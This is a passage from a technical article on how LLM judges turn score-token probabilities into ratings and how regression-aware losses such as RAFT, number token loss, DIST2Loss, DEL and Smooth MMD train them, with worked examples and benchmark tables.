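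A chain of thought makes this harder. Suppose that after reasoning, the judge assigns a probability of 0.99 to "7" and 0.01 to "8" for one response, and 0.98 and 0.02 for the other. The means, 7.01 and 7.02, break the tie, but the difference is so small that it may reflect the phrasing of the two chains more than the quality of the responses.

Ties remain common with newer judges. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) studied judges that pick the best of several responses to a prompt, and measured how often they gave two responses the same score:

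| Judge | Pairs tied | Correct order when not tied | Share of the possible improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.8% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.7% | 77.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 57.8% | 74.8% | 43.6% |

The last column compares the judge's picks with perfect selection. When the judges give two responses different scores, all three are about equally good at ordering them. GPT-5.2 gives different scores much more often, which is probably why its picks are so much better. Recalibrating the scores with a function that keeps their order did not improve selection, because such a function can't break ties.

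Wang and colleagues also looked for better summaries of the distribution than the mean. Several of these were risk-averse, which means that they penalise a response if the judge gives it some chance of being bad. The risk-averse mean subtracts the lower semideviation, a measure of how far the distribution extends below its own mean μ:

risk-averse mean = μ − √( Σ p(s) · max(μ − s, 0)² ).

Suppose the judge puts all its probability on "6" for response A, and 0.8 on "7" and 0.2 on "2" for response B. Both means are 6. For B, the sum is 0.2 × 4² = 3.2, whose square root is about 1.79, so its risk-averse mean is about 4.21. A's scores have no spread, so its risk-averse mean is still 6 and it wins. Under the mode, B would have won by 7 to 6.

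Risk-averse methods often improved the judges' performance, plausibly because a small probability on a low score can indicate that the model has partly detected a mistake, which is the information needed to judge pairs where one response contains a subtle error. But the risk penalty has no effect unless the score distribution has a lower tail, and a chain of thought tends to remove that tail.

### Why one chain leaves so little spread

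Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's judgment distributions in pointwise scoring had an average standard deviation of 0.103 without a chain of thought and 0.039 with one. These figures are presumably fractions of the scale, which would make them about 0.8 and 0.3 points on a scale from 1 to 9. A distribution whose standard deviation shrinks by this ratio loses about 86% of its variance.

The law of total variance shows where the lost variance can go. Let Y be the score and C the chain of thought that the judge writes before it. Then

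Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | C)] + Var(E[Y | C]).

The first term is the average spread in scores after a chain has been written. The second is the spread between the mean scores of different chains. A program that reads the score probabilities after one chain measures only the first kind of spread.

Suppose a judge scores an explanation of photosynthesis from 1 to 9 after writing one of two equally likely chains of thought. The first chain focuses on a missing step, and the judge then assigns probabilities of 0.1 to "3", 0.8 to "4" and 0.1 to "5". The second focuses on the explanation's clear structure, and the judge then assigns 0.1 to "7", 0.8 to "8" and 0.1 to "9".

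| | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first chain | 4 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| After the second chain | 8 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Over both chains | 6 | 4.2 | 2.05 |

The total variance of 4.2 consists of 0.2 within the chains and 4 between them. Writing a chain removes the between-chain variance from the judge's score distribution, so the judge appears nearly certain after either chain, even though its score on the next run could be four points away. The mean after one chain also equals the mode, 4 or 8, so RAIL does not change the score.

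Averaging several runs of the judge brings the score closer to the full mean of 6. If the program averages the means of n independent chains, the expected squared distance from the full mean is 4/n, which is 4 for one chain, 0.8 for five and 0.2 for twenty. Chiang and Lee averaged twenty answers and Wang and colleagues read one chain, which could account for much of the disagreement between them.

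However, averaging over chains restores the judge's score distribution with reasoning, which may differ from its distribution without reasoning. If every chain makes the same mistake, as GPT-4 might with the $295 answer, the mistake remains in the average. Reasoning can also reduce the total variance by leading the judge to the same conclusion each time.

Yamauchi and colleagues had GPT-4o score each response five times and measured the agreement between the five scores with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for random scores. When the prompt contained criteria and a reference answer, alpha was 0.908 with reasoning and 0.912 without, so reasoning left the total spread about the same. If GPT-4o's distribution after one chain was as narrow with this prompt as Wang and colleagues found, most of the spread with reasoning came from differences between chains. Without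 the criteria, alpha was 0.909 with reasoning and 0.818 without, so reasoning made the judge more consistent in that case.

### Narrower or worse calibrated?

A narrow distribution is a fault only if the judge is wrong more often than its probabilities imply. Otherwise the narrowness is justified, which is what people want from reasoning.

The judge's confidence isn't justified in the photosynthesis example. The first chain leads it to give "4" a probability of 0.8, and the second leads it to give "8" the same probability. Only one score can be correct, so over many responses like this one, the scores it gives a probability of 0.8 would be right at most half the time. If both chains had led to "4", the same narrow distribution could have been well calibrated. Disagreement between chains is therefore a useful test of overconfidence that requires no human labels, although chains that agree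 can still all be wrong.

Wang and colleagues' standard deviations show that reasoning narrows the judgment distribution. Their evidence on calibration is less direct. It comes from a squared error that depends on both whether a judge prefers the wrong response and how strongly. When the mean of the distribution was used as the score, this error was higher with a chain of thought in three of four comparisons. The exception was GPT-4o on RewardBench, where the error was 0.099 with reasoning and 0.102 without. GPT-4o's pointwise distributions were less than half as wide with reasoning, so a much narrower distribution doesn't always come with a larger error.

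Squared error also depends on both calibration and the ability to tell good responses from bad ones. Suppose one judge always states 70% confidence in its choice and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A second judge always states 90% and is right 80% of the time. It is overconfident, yet its squared error is lower, at 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.17. A higher error with reasoning could therefore come from worse calibration, worse choices or both. The fall in accuracy suggests that worse choices were at least part of the cause.

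Research on other tasks gives further reason to distrust a narrow distribution. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) tracked models' uncertainty as they worked through maths problems. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Qwen 2.5's uncertainty fell in a similar way whether the final answer was right or wrong, although the details of the fall helped to predict which answers were correct. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash predict the confidence levels that experts had assigned to climate statements. Reasoning for 64 to 192 tokens raised accuracy from 41.7% to 45.0%, but with longer reasoning the gains shrank and eventually became losses.

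### Evidence from later studies

The closest thing to a replication is Yamauchi and colleagues' experiment on BIGGEN-Bench, which also varied the prompt and the reasoning. GPT-4o's correlations with human scores were:

| Prompt includes | No reasoning, greedy | Reasoning, greedy | No reasoning, mean of five | Reasoning, mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.636 | 0.635 | 0.664 | 0.666 |
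| Criteria only | 0.612 | 0.614 | 0.641 | 0.638 |
| Reference answer only | 0.507 | 0.571 | 0.570 | 0.591 |
| Neither | 0.378 | 0.466 | 0.422 | 0.487 |

Reasoning makes almost no difference when the prompt includes criteria. It helps when the criteria are missing, and helps most when the reference answer is missing too. Presumably the judge uses its reasoning to work out what a good response would look like, which the criteria would otherwise describe.

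This is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' results. RewardBench has no criteria for individual responses, so by Yamauchi and colleagues' findings its judges should have benefited from reasoning. The number of chains may partly explain the difference, since the last column averages five, but reasoning also helps in the greedy columns, which use a single answer. A direct comparison would need the mean of the score distribution after one chain, which Yamauchi and colleagues didn't compute. Wang and colleagues also measure how well judges pick the better of two responses, while Yamauchi and colleagues measure how well scores follow human scores across many tasks.

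*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) supports Wang and colleagues. It used OLMo2-32B, an open model, to grade hundreds of thousands of short texts from 0 to 2. The researchers started with an existing prompt that asked for an explanation and then a score. When they reversed the order, the judge agreed better with human annotators, and a verdict took 10 tokens instead of about 150. The paper is about steering what language models write and used the judge only as a tool, so the researchers had no stake in which order worked better.

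Work on how to extract a score is consistent with the comparison of mode and mean. *JudgeMoE* (2026) found that the rule for extracting a score from the distribution and the range of scores both change how small open judges behave. For judges that reason, *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025) reports that single verdicts on pairs of responses remain noisy, and that majority votes give inconsistent results when the judge can declare a tie. Its method draws many independent samples, each with its own reasoning, and fits a model to the whole pattern of ratings.

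In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models scored each candidate solution to research-level maths problems from 1 to 10 in 64 separate calls. The average scores ranked the solutions in nearly the same order under three different prompts, with rank correlations above 0.9. Two Qwen judges in the same study gave almost every solution a score close to 10. Averaging more calls would do little for judges like these, because if every chain ends near 10, the scores hardly vary between chains.

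## Training on squared error: RAFT

Averaging can't help a judge that gives nearly every answer a 10. Its probabilities have to change through training, but cross-entropy training ignores how far a wrong score is from the right one. Lukasik, Meng and colleagues, the team behind RAIL, put the RAIL mean into the training loss in *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2025). They call the method regression-aware fine-tuning, or RAFT. It is unrelated to reward-ranked fine-tuning, which has the same acronym.

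### How the loss works

RAFT needs a score grid, which is a list of the numbers that count as scores. For star ratings, the grid is 1 to 5. The training program gives the model a prompt that ends where the score is due, looks up the probability of each grid number as the next token, and computes the expected score μ, which is the RAIL mean. The loss is the squared difference between μ and the correct score y*:

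loss = (y* − μ)².

If μ is 3.7, the loss is 0.09 when the correct score is 4 and 7.29 when it is 1.

A single pass over the prompt gives the probabilities of all five scores, so the program doesn't have to sample one. Because the mean is a smooth function of those probabilities, the program can also calculate how a small change to any of the model's weights would change the loss.

Training on the errors of sampled scores would also have a different effect. If s is a score drawn from the model, its average squared error is

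Σ p(s) · (y* − s)² = (y* − μ)² + Var(s).

The variance term rewards the model for putting all its probability on one score. Lukasik and colleagues prove that the best model under this loss does exactly that, choosing the grid score closest to the true mean. With a grid of whole numbers, it could never report 3.7. On STSB, the sentence similarity benchmark from the RAIL experiments, training a 9-billion-parameter model this way gave an RMSE of 0.98, against 0.40 with RAFT. (The paper's main results give 0.51 for RAFT with the same model and dataset, and don't explain the difference.)

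### Three lemmas

The best prediction under squared error is the mean true score, so the paper's lemmas measure how far a reported score is from that mean. They measure the model's misfit by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities match the true ones and grows as the two differ more.

Lemma 1 concerns cross-entropy training followed by greedy decoding. Suppose 51% of readers would give an essay a 0 and 49% would give it a 5. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly has minimized cross-entropy, but greedy decoding outputs 0, while the mean score is 2.45. The squared gap between the two is about 6. By the lemma, however small the model's error in fitting the score distribution, there are cases where this squared gap is at least (N/2)², where N is the highest score. For N = 5, that is 6.25.

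Reporting the mean fixes this example, but Lemma 2 shows that the mean can still be far off when the KL divergence is small. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.55 for a 0 and 0.45 for a 5, and the model swaps them. The KL divergence is only 0.02, but the model's mean is 2.75 and the true mean is 2.25, so the squared gap is 0.25. If the model swapped the probabilities of a 2 and a 3 instead, the KL divergence would still be 0.02, but the squared gap would be only 0.01. With a 0 and a 100, the squared gap would be 100. In general, a KL divergence of ε can produce a squared gap of at least (N/4)² · ε.

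Both lemmas prove only that such cases exist. The proofs use readers who split almost evenly between the two ends of the scale, and they don't show how often real scores are split this way.

Lemma 3 shows that if the grid contains the lowest and highest possible scores, even if it contains no others, the probabilities that minimise the RAFT loss have exactly the true mean. With a grid of only 1 and 5, a model can express 3.7 by putting a probability of 0.325 on "1" and 0.675 on "5".

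Experiments support this. On Amazon reviews of wireless products, a 2-billion-parameter model had an RMSE of 0.47 with the full grid, 0.48 with only "1" and "9", and 0.48 with "5" alone. A single token can be enough because tokens outside the grid add nothing to the sum. The model can predict 3.7 by giving "5" a probability of 0.74 and spreading the rest over any other tokens. Models usually trained faster with the full grid, however. On this dataset, the model reached its best result after 1,000 steps with the full grid and 3,000 with "5" alone.

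The lemma implies that the RAFT loss is the same for all distributions with the same mean, such as 3.7. After training, a probability of 0.675 on "5" therefore need not mean that the response has a 67.5% chance of deserving a 5. Anyone who needs the distribution's spread as well as its mean, for example to compute a risk-averse score, can't assume that the spread is accurate.

### What each loss does to the score tokens

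The model computes a number called a logit for each token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. The gradient of the loss with respect to a token's logit is the rate at which the loss rises as that logit rises. Training moves the logit in the direction opposite to its gradient, so a token with a negative gradient becomes more probable.

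Under cross-entropy, the gradient for the score k is

p(k) − 1 if k is the correct score, and p(k) otherwise.

For RAFT, the first step is to see how the mean responds to one logit. Raising the logit of k by a small amount raises p(k) in proportion to p(k) · (1 − p(k)) and lowers every other p(s) in proportion to p(s) · p(k). Multiplying each change by its score and adding them up gives p(k) · (k − μ). By the chain rule, the gradient of the squared error is then

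2 · (μ − y*) · p(k) · (k − μ).

The two judges in the earlier example both gave the correct score, "1", a probability of 0.6. One put the remaining 0.4 on "2", which gives a mean of 1.4, and the other put it on "5", which gives a mean of 2.6.

| | Cross-entropy, rest on "2" | Cross-entropy, rest on "5" | RAFT, rest on "2" | RAFT, rest on "5" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient for "1" | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.19 | −3.07 |
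| Gradient for the wrong score | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.19 | +3.07 |

Cross-entropy corrects both judges equally. RAFT corrects the second judge 16 times as strongly, which is also the ratio of their squared errors.

RAFT can also raise scores that are wrong. Suppose the correct score is 4 and the model gives each of the five scores a probability of 0.2, so its mean is 3:

| Gradient for | "1" | "2" | "3" | "4" | "5" |
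|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| RAFT | +0.8 | +0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.8 |

RAFT pushes "5" up twice as hard as the correct score, because probability on "5" raises the mean faster. This may be part of why Lukasik and colleagues found that RAFT training on STSB usually spread the digit probabilities out more, even as the errors fell. They consider this an advantage because the loss doesn't force the model to look certain. However, the loss also doesn't make the spread match the model's real uncertainty.

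### Confidently wrong answers

The factor p(k) makes the RAFT gradient for the correct score very small when the model is confidently wrong. Suppose the correct score is 1 and the model puts probability q on "1" and the rest on "5". The gradient for "1" is −(1 − q) under cross-entropy and −32 · q · (1 − q)² under RAFT.

| Probability of the correct score | Cross-entropy loss | Cross-entropy gradient | RAFT loss | RAFT gradient |
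|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.51 | −0.40 | 2.56 | −3.07 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | −0.90 | 12.96 | −2.59 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | −0.99 | 15.68 | −0.31 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | −1.00 | 16.00 | −0.003 |

In the last row, the prediction is about as wrong as the scale allows, yet RAFT provides almost no correction. The correction is this small whenever nearly all the probability is on one wrong score, because k − μ is close to zero for that score and p(k) is close to zero for every other score.

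Researchers in computer vision had already run into this problem. *Bias-Compensated Integral Regression for Human Pose Estimation* (2023) studies models that locate a joint, such as an elbow, by taking the mean of a probability map over an image. The gradient there also contains the predicted probability as a factor, so it vanishes where the map is close to zero, which slows training. The paper proposes adding a loss on the map itself early in training and dropping it later. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Expectation of Label Distribution for Facial Age and Attractiveness Estimation*, also combined two losses to train a model that estimates age from photographs. One compared the predicted distribution of ages with a target distribution, and the other was the absolute error of the mean. Tsiolis, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression*, analyze a simplified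 classification problem theoretically. They find that with a squared loss on top of a softmax, the error late in training falls in proportion to one over the square root of training time, while with cross-entropy it falls in proportion to one over training time.

The simplest remedy for a judge is to add a cross-entropy term, whose gradient for the correct score stays close to −1 when the model is confidently wrong. The original RAFT loss has no such term, but Zhang and colleagues include one in the formula they label RAFT, so the name can refer to two different losses. Chiang and colleagues also add one in TRACT, where the judge has to learn to write its reasoning as well. Other researchers have replaced the squared error of the mean with losses on the whole distribution.

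### Regression heads

There is an older way to train a language model on squared error, which is to stop using its text output altogether. A regression head is a small added component that turns the model's internal numbers directly into a prediction. In its simplest form it computes

prediction = b + w · h,

where h is a list of numbers that represents the input, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Some heads average the model's representations of all the input tokens. The head in the paper's main comparison uses the logit of one special token at the end of the prompt.

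RAFT with a grid of single digits is close to a regression head. Both compute a weighted sum of the model's outputs, but RAFT applies its weights to probabilities instead of raw logits, and the weights are fixed at 1 to 5 for the digits and zero for all other tokens. Before training, RAFT predicts the RAIL mean of the original model, which is often a reasonable guess. A new head usually starts with a large error because the model's earlier training did not prepare it for that output. In the paper's tests, RAFT began with a much lower error than the head and needed fewer steps to reach its best result.

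### Results with Gemma-2

The main experiments used Gemma-2, a family of open models from Google, on three categories of Amazon reviews and on STSB. For each review category, the models trained on 10,000 reviews and predicted the star ratings of 1,500 others. The table gives the RMSE, averaged over three training runs. "Standard" means cross-entropy training, with greedy decoding unless the column is labeled RAIL.

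| Dataset | Model size | Standard | Standard with RAIL | Regression head | RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless | 2B | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Wireless | 9B | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Personal care | 2B | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Personal care | 9B | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Music | 2B | 1.16 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Music | 9B | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| STSB | 2B | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
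| STSB | 9B | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

RAFT has the lowest error in seven of the eight rows and ties with the head in the other. But most of the improvement comes from training on squared error, which the head does too. Averaged over all the rows, the RMSE is 0.77 for standard training, 0.68 with RAIL, 0.51 for the head and 0.49 for RAFT.

RAIL lowered the standard models' error in seven of the eight rows. The exception was the 9B model on Wireless, where it raised the error from 0.78 to 0.86, more than the variation between training runs. The mean is the best summary of the model's own probabilities, so those probabilities must have been wrong in a way that hurt the mean more than the mode. Lemma 2 allows for this, but the paper doesn't discuss the case and describes RAIL as an improvement on greedy decoding after standard training.

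The head did better than RAFT in a few of the paper's other tests. With the 27B Gemma-2 model, it had an RMSE of 0.47 on Music, against 0.49 for RAFT, although RAFT did better on the other datasets. With the smallest PaLM-2 model on STSB, the two were about equal, at 0.61 and 0.62.

The standard models may be a weak baseline. On Music, cross-entropy training reduced the 27B model's error only from 1.26 to 1.23, which is surprisingly little for 10,000 examples. For the standard 2B and 9B models on Wireless, the paper's main results give errors of 0.70 and 0.78, but another table gives 0.83 and 0.82. RAFT is well ahead with either set of figures, but the size of its lead is uncertain. On MovieLens, a set of film ratings with about 800,000 training examples, RAFT's lead was much smaller, with errors of 0.95 for standard training, 0.91 for the head and 0.89 for RAFT. Song and Bahri (2025), in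 *Decoding-Based Regression*, found that components trained with cross-entropy to write out numbers token by token did as well as ordinary regression heads on standard regression tasks.

A large language model may also be unnecessary if the only output needed is a number. On STSB, RoBERTa Large, an older model with 356 million parameters, had an RMSE of 0.59 with a regression head. The 2B Gemma model had the same RMSE with standard training and a slightly lower one, 0.54, with RAFT.

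### Training from random weights

Lukasik and colleagues attribute RAFT's advantage over the head to pre-training, the first phase, in which a language model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. RAFT keeps using next-token probabilities, while a head requires a new kind of output. To test this explanation, they repeated the training with random initial weights, which removes everything the model learned in pre-training. They used the Wireless reviews and a synthetic task of predicting one number from another.

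| RMSE | Pre-trained, head | Pre-trained, RAFT | Random, head | Random, RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless, 2B | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 1.85 |
| Wireless, 9B | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 1.89 |
| Synthetic, 2B | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.327 | 1.704 |
| Synthetic, 9B | 0.017 | 0.006 | 0.147 | 1.092 |

With random weights, RAFT did much worse than the head every time. An RMSE of 1.85 on star ratings is very poor, since always answering 3 would give an RMSE of at most 2. RAFT's advantage therefore depends on pre-training, as the researchers expected.

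It is less clear what pre-training contributes. The usual meaning of the digits, with "5" standing for more than "4", can't explain much of RAFT's final accuracy. When Lukasik and colleagues reversed the digits, so that "1" counted as 5 and "5" as 1, the 2B model's error on Wireless rose only from 0.47 to 0.48. Using the letters "a" to "e" also gave 0.48. Month names raised the 2B model's error to 0.83, but the 9B model's error was 0.47 with month names and 0.45 with digits. With 10,000 examples, the models could mostly relearn what each token stood for. The usual meaning of the digits may matter more with less data.

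The vanishing gradient could also be part of the explanation. Gemma-2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and a model with random weights spreads its probability over all of them, so each digit has a probability of about 0.000004. If the correct score is 4, the RAFT gradient for "5" is roughly −0.00016, while the cross-entropy gradient for "4" is almost −1. Pre-training avoids this by concentrating the probability on digits before RAFT begins. But the vanishing gradient can't be the full explanation, because Adafactor, the optimiser in these experiments, scales up small gradients, and standard training also failed from random weights.

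Lukasik and colleagues tried more flexible versions of RAFT, in which training could adjust the weights that are normally fixed at 1 to 5. The results on Wireless were the same or slightly worse. These versions had to start from the ordinary RAFT weights, because they trained badly from random ones.

### An outside comparison

Su and Lease tested RAFT against other methods with four newer language models on six datasets, which covered sentence similarity, translation quality and the quality of statistical code. On average, RAFT's predictions had a Pearson correlation of 0.661 with the human scores. Cross-entropy training reached 0.572 with ordinary decoding and 0.618 with RAIL, and the best simple regression head reached 0.563.

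Their own method, RELISH, did better still, at 0.729. It is a more elaborate regression head that goes over the language model's representations of all the input tokens three times to gather information for the score, while the model's weights stay fixed. Staying close to next-token prediction is therefore not essential for good results, but it seems to help when data is scarce. RAFT was the best method with fewer than 256 training examples, and RELISH scaled better beyond 512 examples.

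Some of Su and Lease's objections to RAFT apply less to judges than to their own datasets. They object to the amount of computation, which, as with RAIL, comes from numbers that take several tokens, such as 1.250. RAFT must also keep the calculation for every candidate in memory during training. Su and Lease point out that RAFT can't predict anything above the top of its grid, which doesn't matter on a scale that ends at 5. A third concern is that probability on tokens that aren't scores lowers the mean, as it can with RAIL. When Lukasik and colleagues divided by the grid's total probability, the error on STSB didn't change. This suggests the problem is minor for texts similar to the training data, but it could still arise with unfamiliar texts. For people who don't have the resources to retrain a whole model, *SPR-RAFT* trains an add-on of about 1.6 megabytes and uses it to predict quantities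 such as how long a clinical trial will take.

None of the RAFT paper's experiments involved grading with a rubric. A star rating is the reviewer's own summary of an opinion the review usually makes plain, and a similarity score compares two sentences, but a judge may have to find a subtle mistake in a long answer or apply a criterion it has never seen. The prompt for the Amazon reviews also included an instruction not to explain the rating, so the paper doesn't show whether RAFT works with written reasoning. Chiang and colleagues later found that RAFT without reasoning did better than cross-entropy training with reasoning, on average over the four judge test sets.

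## Losses that compare whole digit distributions: number token loss and its successors

A loss on the mean predicted score is the same for a correct judge and for one whose errors cancel out. Suppose the correct score is 3 and a judge puts half its probability on "1" and half on "5". Its mean is 3, so the RAFT loss, the squared difference between the mean and the correct score, is zero. The gradient is also zero, so training doesn't change the judge.

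This matters to anyone who reads the distribution as the judge's uncertainty. The split judge's scores have a standard deviation of 2, while a judge with all its probability on "3" has a standard deviation of 0. Someone who sends uncertain cases to a human reviewer would therefore send this response if the split judge scored it, but not if the other did. The risk-averse mean would be about 1.59 for the split judge and 3 for the other.

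### Number token loss

In *Regress, Don't Guess*, Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues (2024) proposed number token loss (NTL), mainly to make language models better at arithmetic. NTL applies wherever the correct token is a number, and they always add it to cross-entropy, usually with a weight of 0.3. It has two versions.

The squared-error version is the RAFT loss, as Zausinger and colleagues note, so it is zero for the split judge. They think such cases are rare in practice and expect the cross-entropy term to correct them.

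The other version uses the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, counting work as probability moved times distance. When there is one correct score, all the probability has to move there, so

loss = Σ p(s) · |s − y*|.

For the split judge, this is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. It is zero only when all the probability is on "3".

A higher loss doesn't guarantee a strong correction, however. If W is the value of the loss, its gradient for the score k is p(k) · (|k − y*| − W), which contains the same factor p(k) that makes the RAFT gradient vanish. Suppose the split judge puts 0.02 on "3" and 0.49 on each of "1" and "5". The gradient for "3" is then about −0.04 under the Wasserstein loss and −0.98 under cross-entropy, so nearly all of the correction would come from cross-entropy at first.

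In a test on addition and subtraction, T5-small, a model with 60 million parameters, answered 34% of problems correctly when trained with cross-entropy alone. Adding number token loss at a weight of 0.3 raised this to 41% with the squared version and 43% with the Wasserstein version. At a weight of 2, the squared version fell to 33% and the Wasserstein version to 41%. Errors that cancel out may partly explain the squared version's larger drop, since they matter more when cross-entropy has less relative weight.

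The experiment closest to judging used rJokes, where the model predicts how funny people found a joke. The Wasserstein version of NTL reduced T5-small's RMSE from 2.01 to 1.81, about the same as a regression head at 1.82. The share of exactly correct predictions stayed at 30%, so the gain came from smaller errors. The comparison doesn't include a cross-entropy model with RAIL, which might have closed some of the gap without any new training. More recently, *HouseholdBench* (2026) found that adding NTL to ordinary fine-tuning improved predictions of households' economic behaviour.

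The Wasserstein version has a different problem, because it favours putting all the probability on the median rating, however much the raters disagree. Suppose that 40% of raters would give a response a 3, 35% a 4 and 25% a 5. Averaged over these raters, the loss is 0.85 with all the probability on "3", 0.65 with all of it on "4" and 1.15 with all of it on "5". Spreading the probability gives a weighted average of these values, so the loss is lowest with everything on "4", the median. Cross-entropy alone would reproduce the raters' frequencies. Adding the Wasserstein loss to it with a weight of 0.3 changes the best distribution only slightly, to about 40%, 37% and 23%. With a weight of 2, as in the humour experiment, the best distribution becomes about 36%, 49% and 15%, which understates the raters' disagreement.

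### Soft targets: DIST2Loss

Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Metric Distance to Discrete Autoregressive Language Models*, put the distance into the target. Their DIST2Loss replaces the single correct score with a distribution centred on it:

q(s) = exp(−(s − y*)² / τ) / Σ exp(−(j − y*)² / τ),

where the sum runs over all scores j, and τ, which is 1 for digits, controls the width. If the correct score is 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, the targets for the five scores are 0.01, 0.21, 0.56, 0.21 and 0.01. The full loss is cross-entropy plus 0.1 times the KL divergence from q to the model's distribution.

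For the split judge, the KL divergence is infinite because the judge gives no probability to "2", "3" or "4". Its gradient with respect to the logit of score k is p(k) − q(k), without the factor that makes the NTL gradient vanish. Minimizing the divergence also raises the logits of "2" and "4", which cross-entropy never does when the correct score is 3.

Chung and colleagues point out that q is also the exact solution of a small reinforcement learning problem. The reward for each token is minus its distance from the correct one, and there is a bonus for spreading out the model's probability. Because the solution is a formula, training doesn't require sampling answers.

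The drawback is that the spread is invented. Zausinger and colleagues make this objection to Gaussian cross-entropy, a very similar method, because it spreads the target even when there is no doubt about the label. A judge trained this way would learn the same spread for an obvious 3 as for a debatable one. With a weight of 0.1, though, the effect should be small, since the combined loss is lowest when the judge puts about 0.96 on "3" and 0.02 on each of its neighbours.

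### Digit Entropy Loss

In *DEL*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) argue that NTL makes digit distributions too sharp and DIST2Loss makes them too flat. In models trained on mathematics, they measured a digit entropy of about 0.1 with cross-entropy, much lower with NTL and above 1 with DIST2Loss. The DIST2Loss figure is surprisingly high. For digits in the middle of the range, the soft target alone has an entropy of about 1.07, but giving it a weight of 0.1 and the correct digit the rest reduces the entropy to about 0.2. The experiment may have used a larger weight.

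Their Digit Entropy Loss (DEL) drops the distance altogether. It adds this penalty to cross-entropy:

penalty = Σ p(k) · b(k),

where b(k) is −log σ(k) for the correct digit and −log(1 − σ(k)) for every other digit. Here σ(k) is the sigmoid of the digit's logit, which turns that logit into a number between 0 and 1 without reference to the other digits. Probability on a wrong digit raises the penalty, but the pressure weakens as the digit's logit falls, whereas NTL keeps charging the full distance. For the split judge, the penalty would be the same if the probability were on "2" and "4" with the same logits.

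The case for dropping distance is that digits in ordinary text are often symbols, as in addresses and serial numbers. In Qwen2.5-7B's internal representations, "0" is closer to "8" than to "1". Adding NTL's distance term to DEL lowered a smaller Qwen model's average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks from 55.1% to 54.3%. With the full DEL method, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 70.6%, compared with 68.3% for cross-entropy, 68.8% for NTL and 69.2% for DIST2Loss.

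This argument is weaker for judges, because the digits on a rubric are ordered and accuracy on maths problems gives no credit for a near miss. Still, DEL also reduced the size of the errors on GSM8K, from 0.72 to 0.63 on a logarithmic scale, while NTL raised it to 0.78. A model that is right more often can have smaller average errors even if its loss ignores the distance between digits.

### Smooth MMD

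Zuo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment*, keep the distance but avoid the soft target. Their method is based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistical measure of the difference between two distributions. Let r(s) be the model's probability for s, minus 1 if s is the correct score. The similarity of two scores is K(i, j) = exp(−(i − j)² / 2σ²), with σ = 2. The loss, which they add to cross-entropy with a weight of 3, is

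Σ K(i, j) · r(i) · r(j) + α · ½ Σ K(i, j) · (r(i) − r(j))².

The first sum, the MMD term, is small when the misplaced probability is close to the correct score. The second sum is a smoothness term, which is large when the errors on neighbouring scores differ sharply. Zuo and colleagues added it because Wasserstein losses can give neighbouring digits very uneven corrections. They set α from the average total similarity of a score to all scores, including itself.

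The table compares the losses for a correct score of 3, computing Smooth MMD over the five possible scores:

| Judge's probability | Squared error of the mean | Wasserstein-1 | MMD term | Smooth MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on "3" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half on "2", half on "4" | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Half on "1", half on "5" | 0 | 2 | 0.35 | 1.09 |
| All on "2" | 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 1.31 |
| All on "1" | 4 | 2 | 0.79 | 1.68 |

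Smooth MMD is zero only for the correct distribution, whereas a loss on the mean is also zero for any wrong distribution with the correct mean. But smooth MMD is lower for the judge split between "1" and "5" than for the one that puts all its probability on "2", because errors on opposite sides of the correct score partly cancel in the MMD term. The Wasserstein loss is lower for the judge that chooses "2". As σ grows, the MMD term approaches the squared error of the mean divided by σ², which is the RAFT loss up to a constant factor.

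On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 55.0% accuracy with cross-entropy, 56.2% with NTL and 57.8% with Smooth MMD. Smooth MMD's largest gains were in reading the time from pictures of clocks, where one model's accuracy rose from 82.4% to 97.6% and its average error fell from 37 minutes to 8.

It is less clear that the distance is responsible. Zuo and colleagues also trained models with only the MMD term, once with the true values of the digits and once with the values shuffled:

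| Accuracy (%) | Cross-entropy | MMD, shuffled values | MMD, true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 54.97 | 56.17 | 57.16 |
| Clock times | 46.39 | 67.98 | 68.61 |

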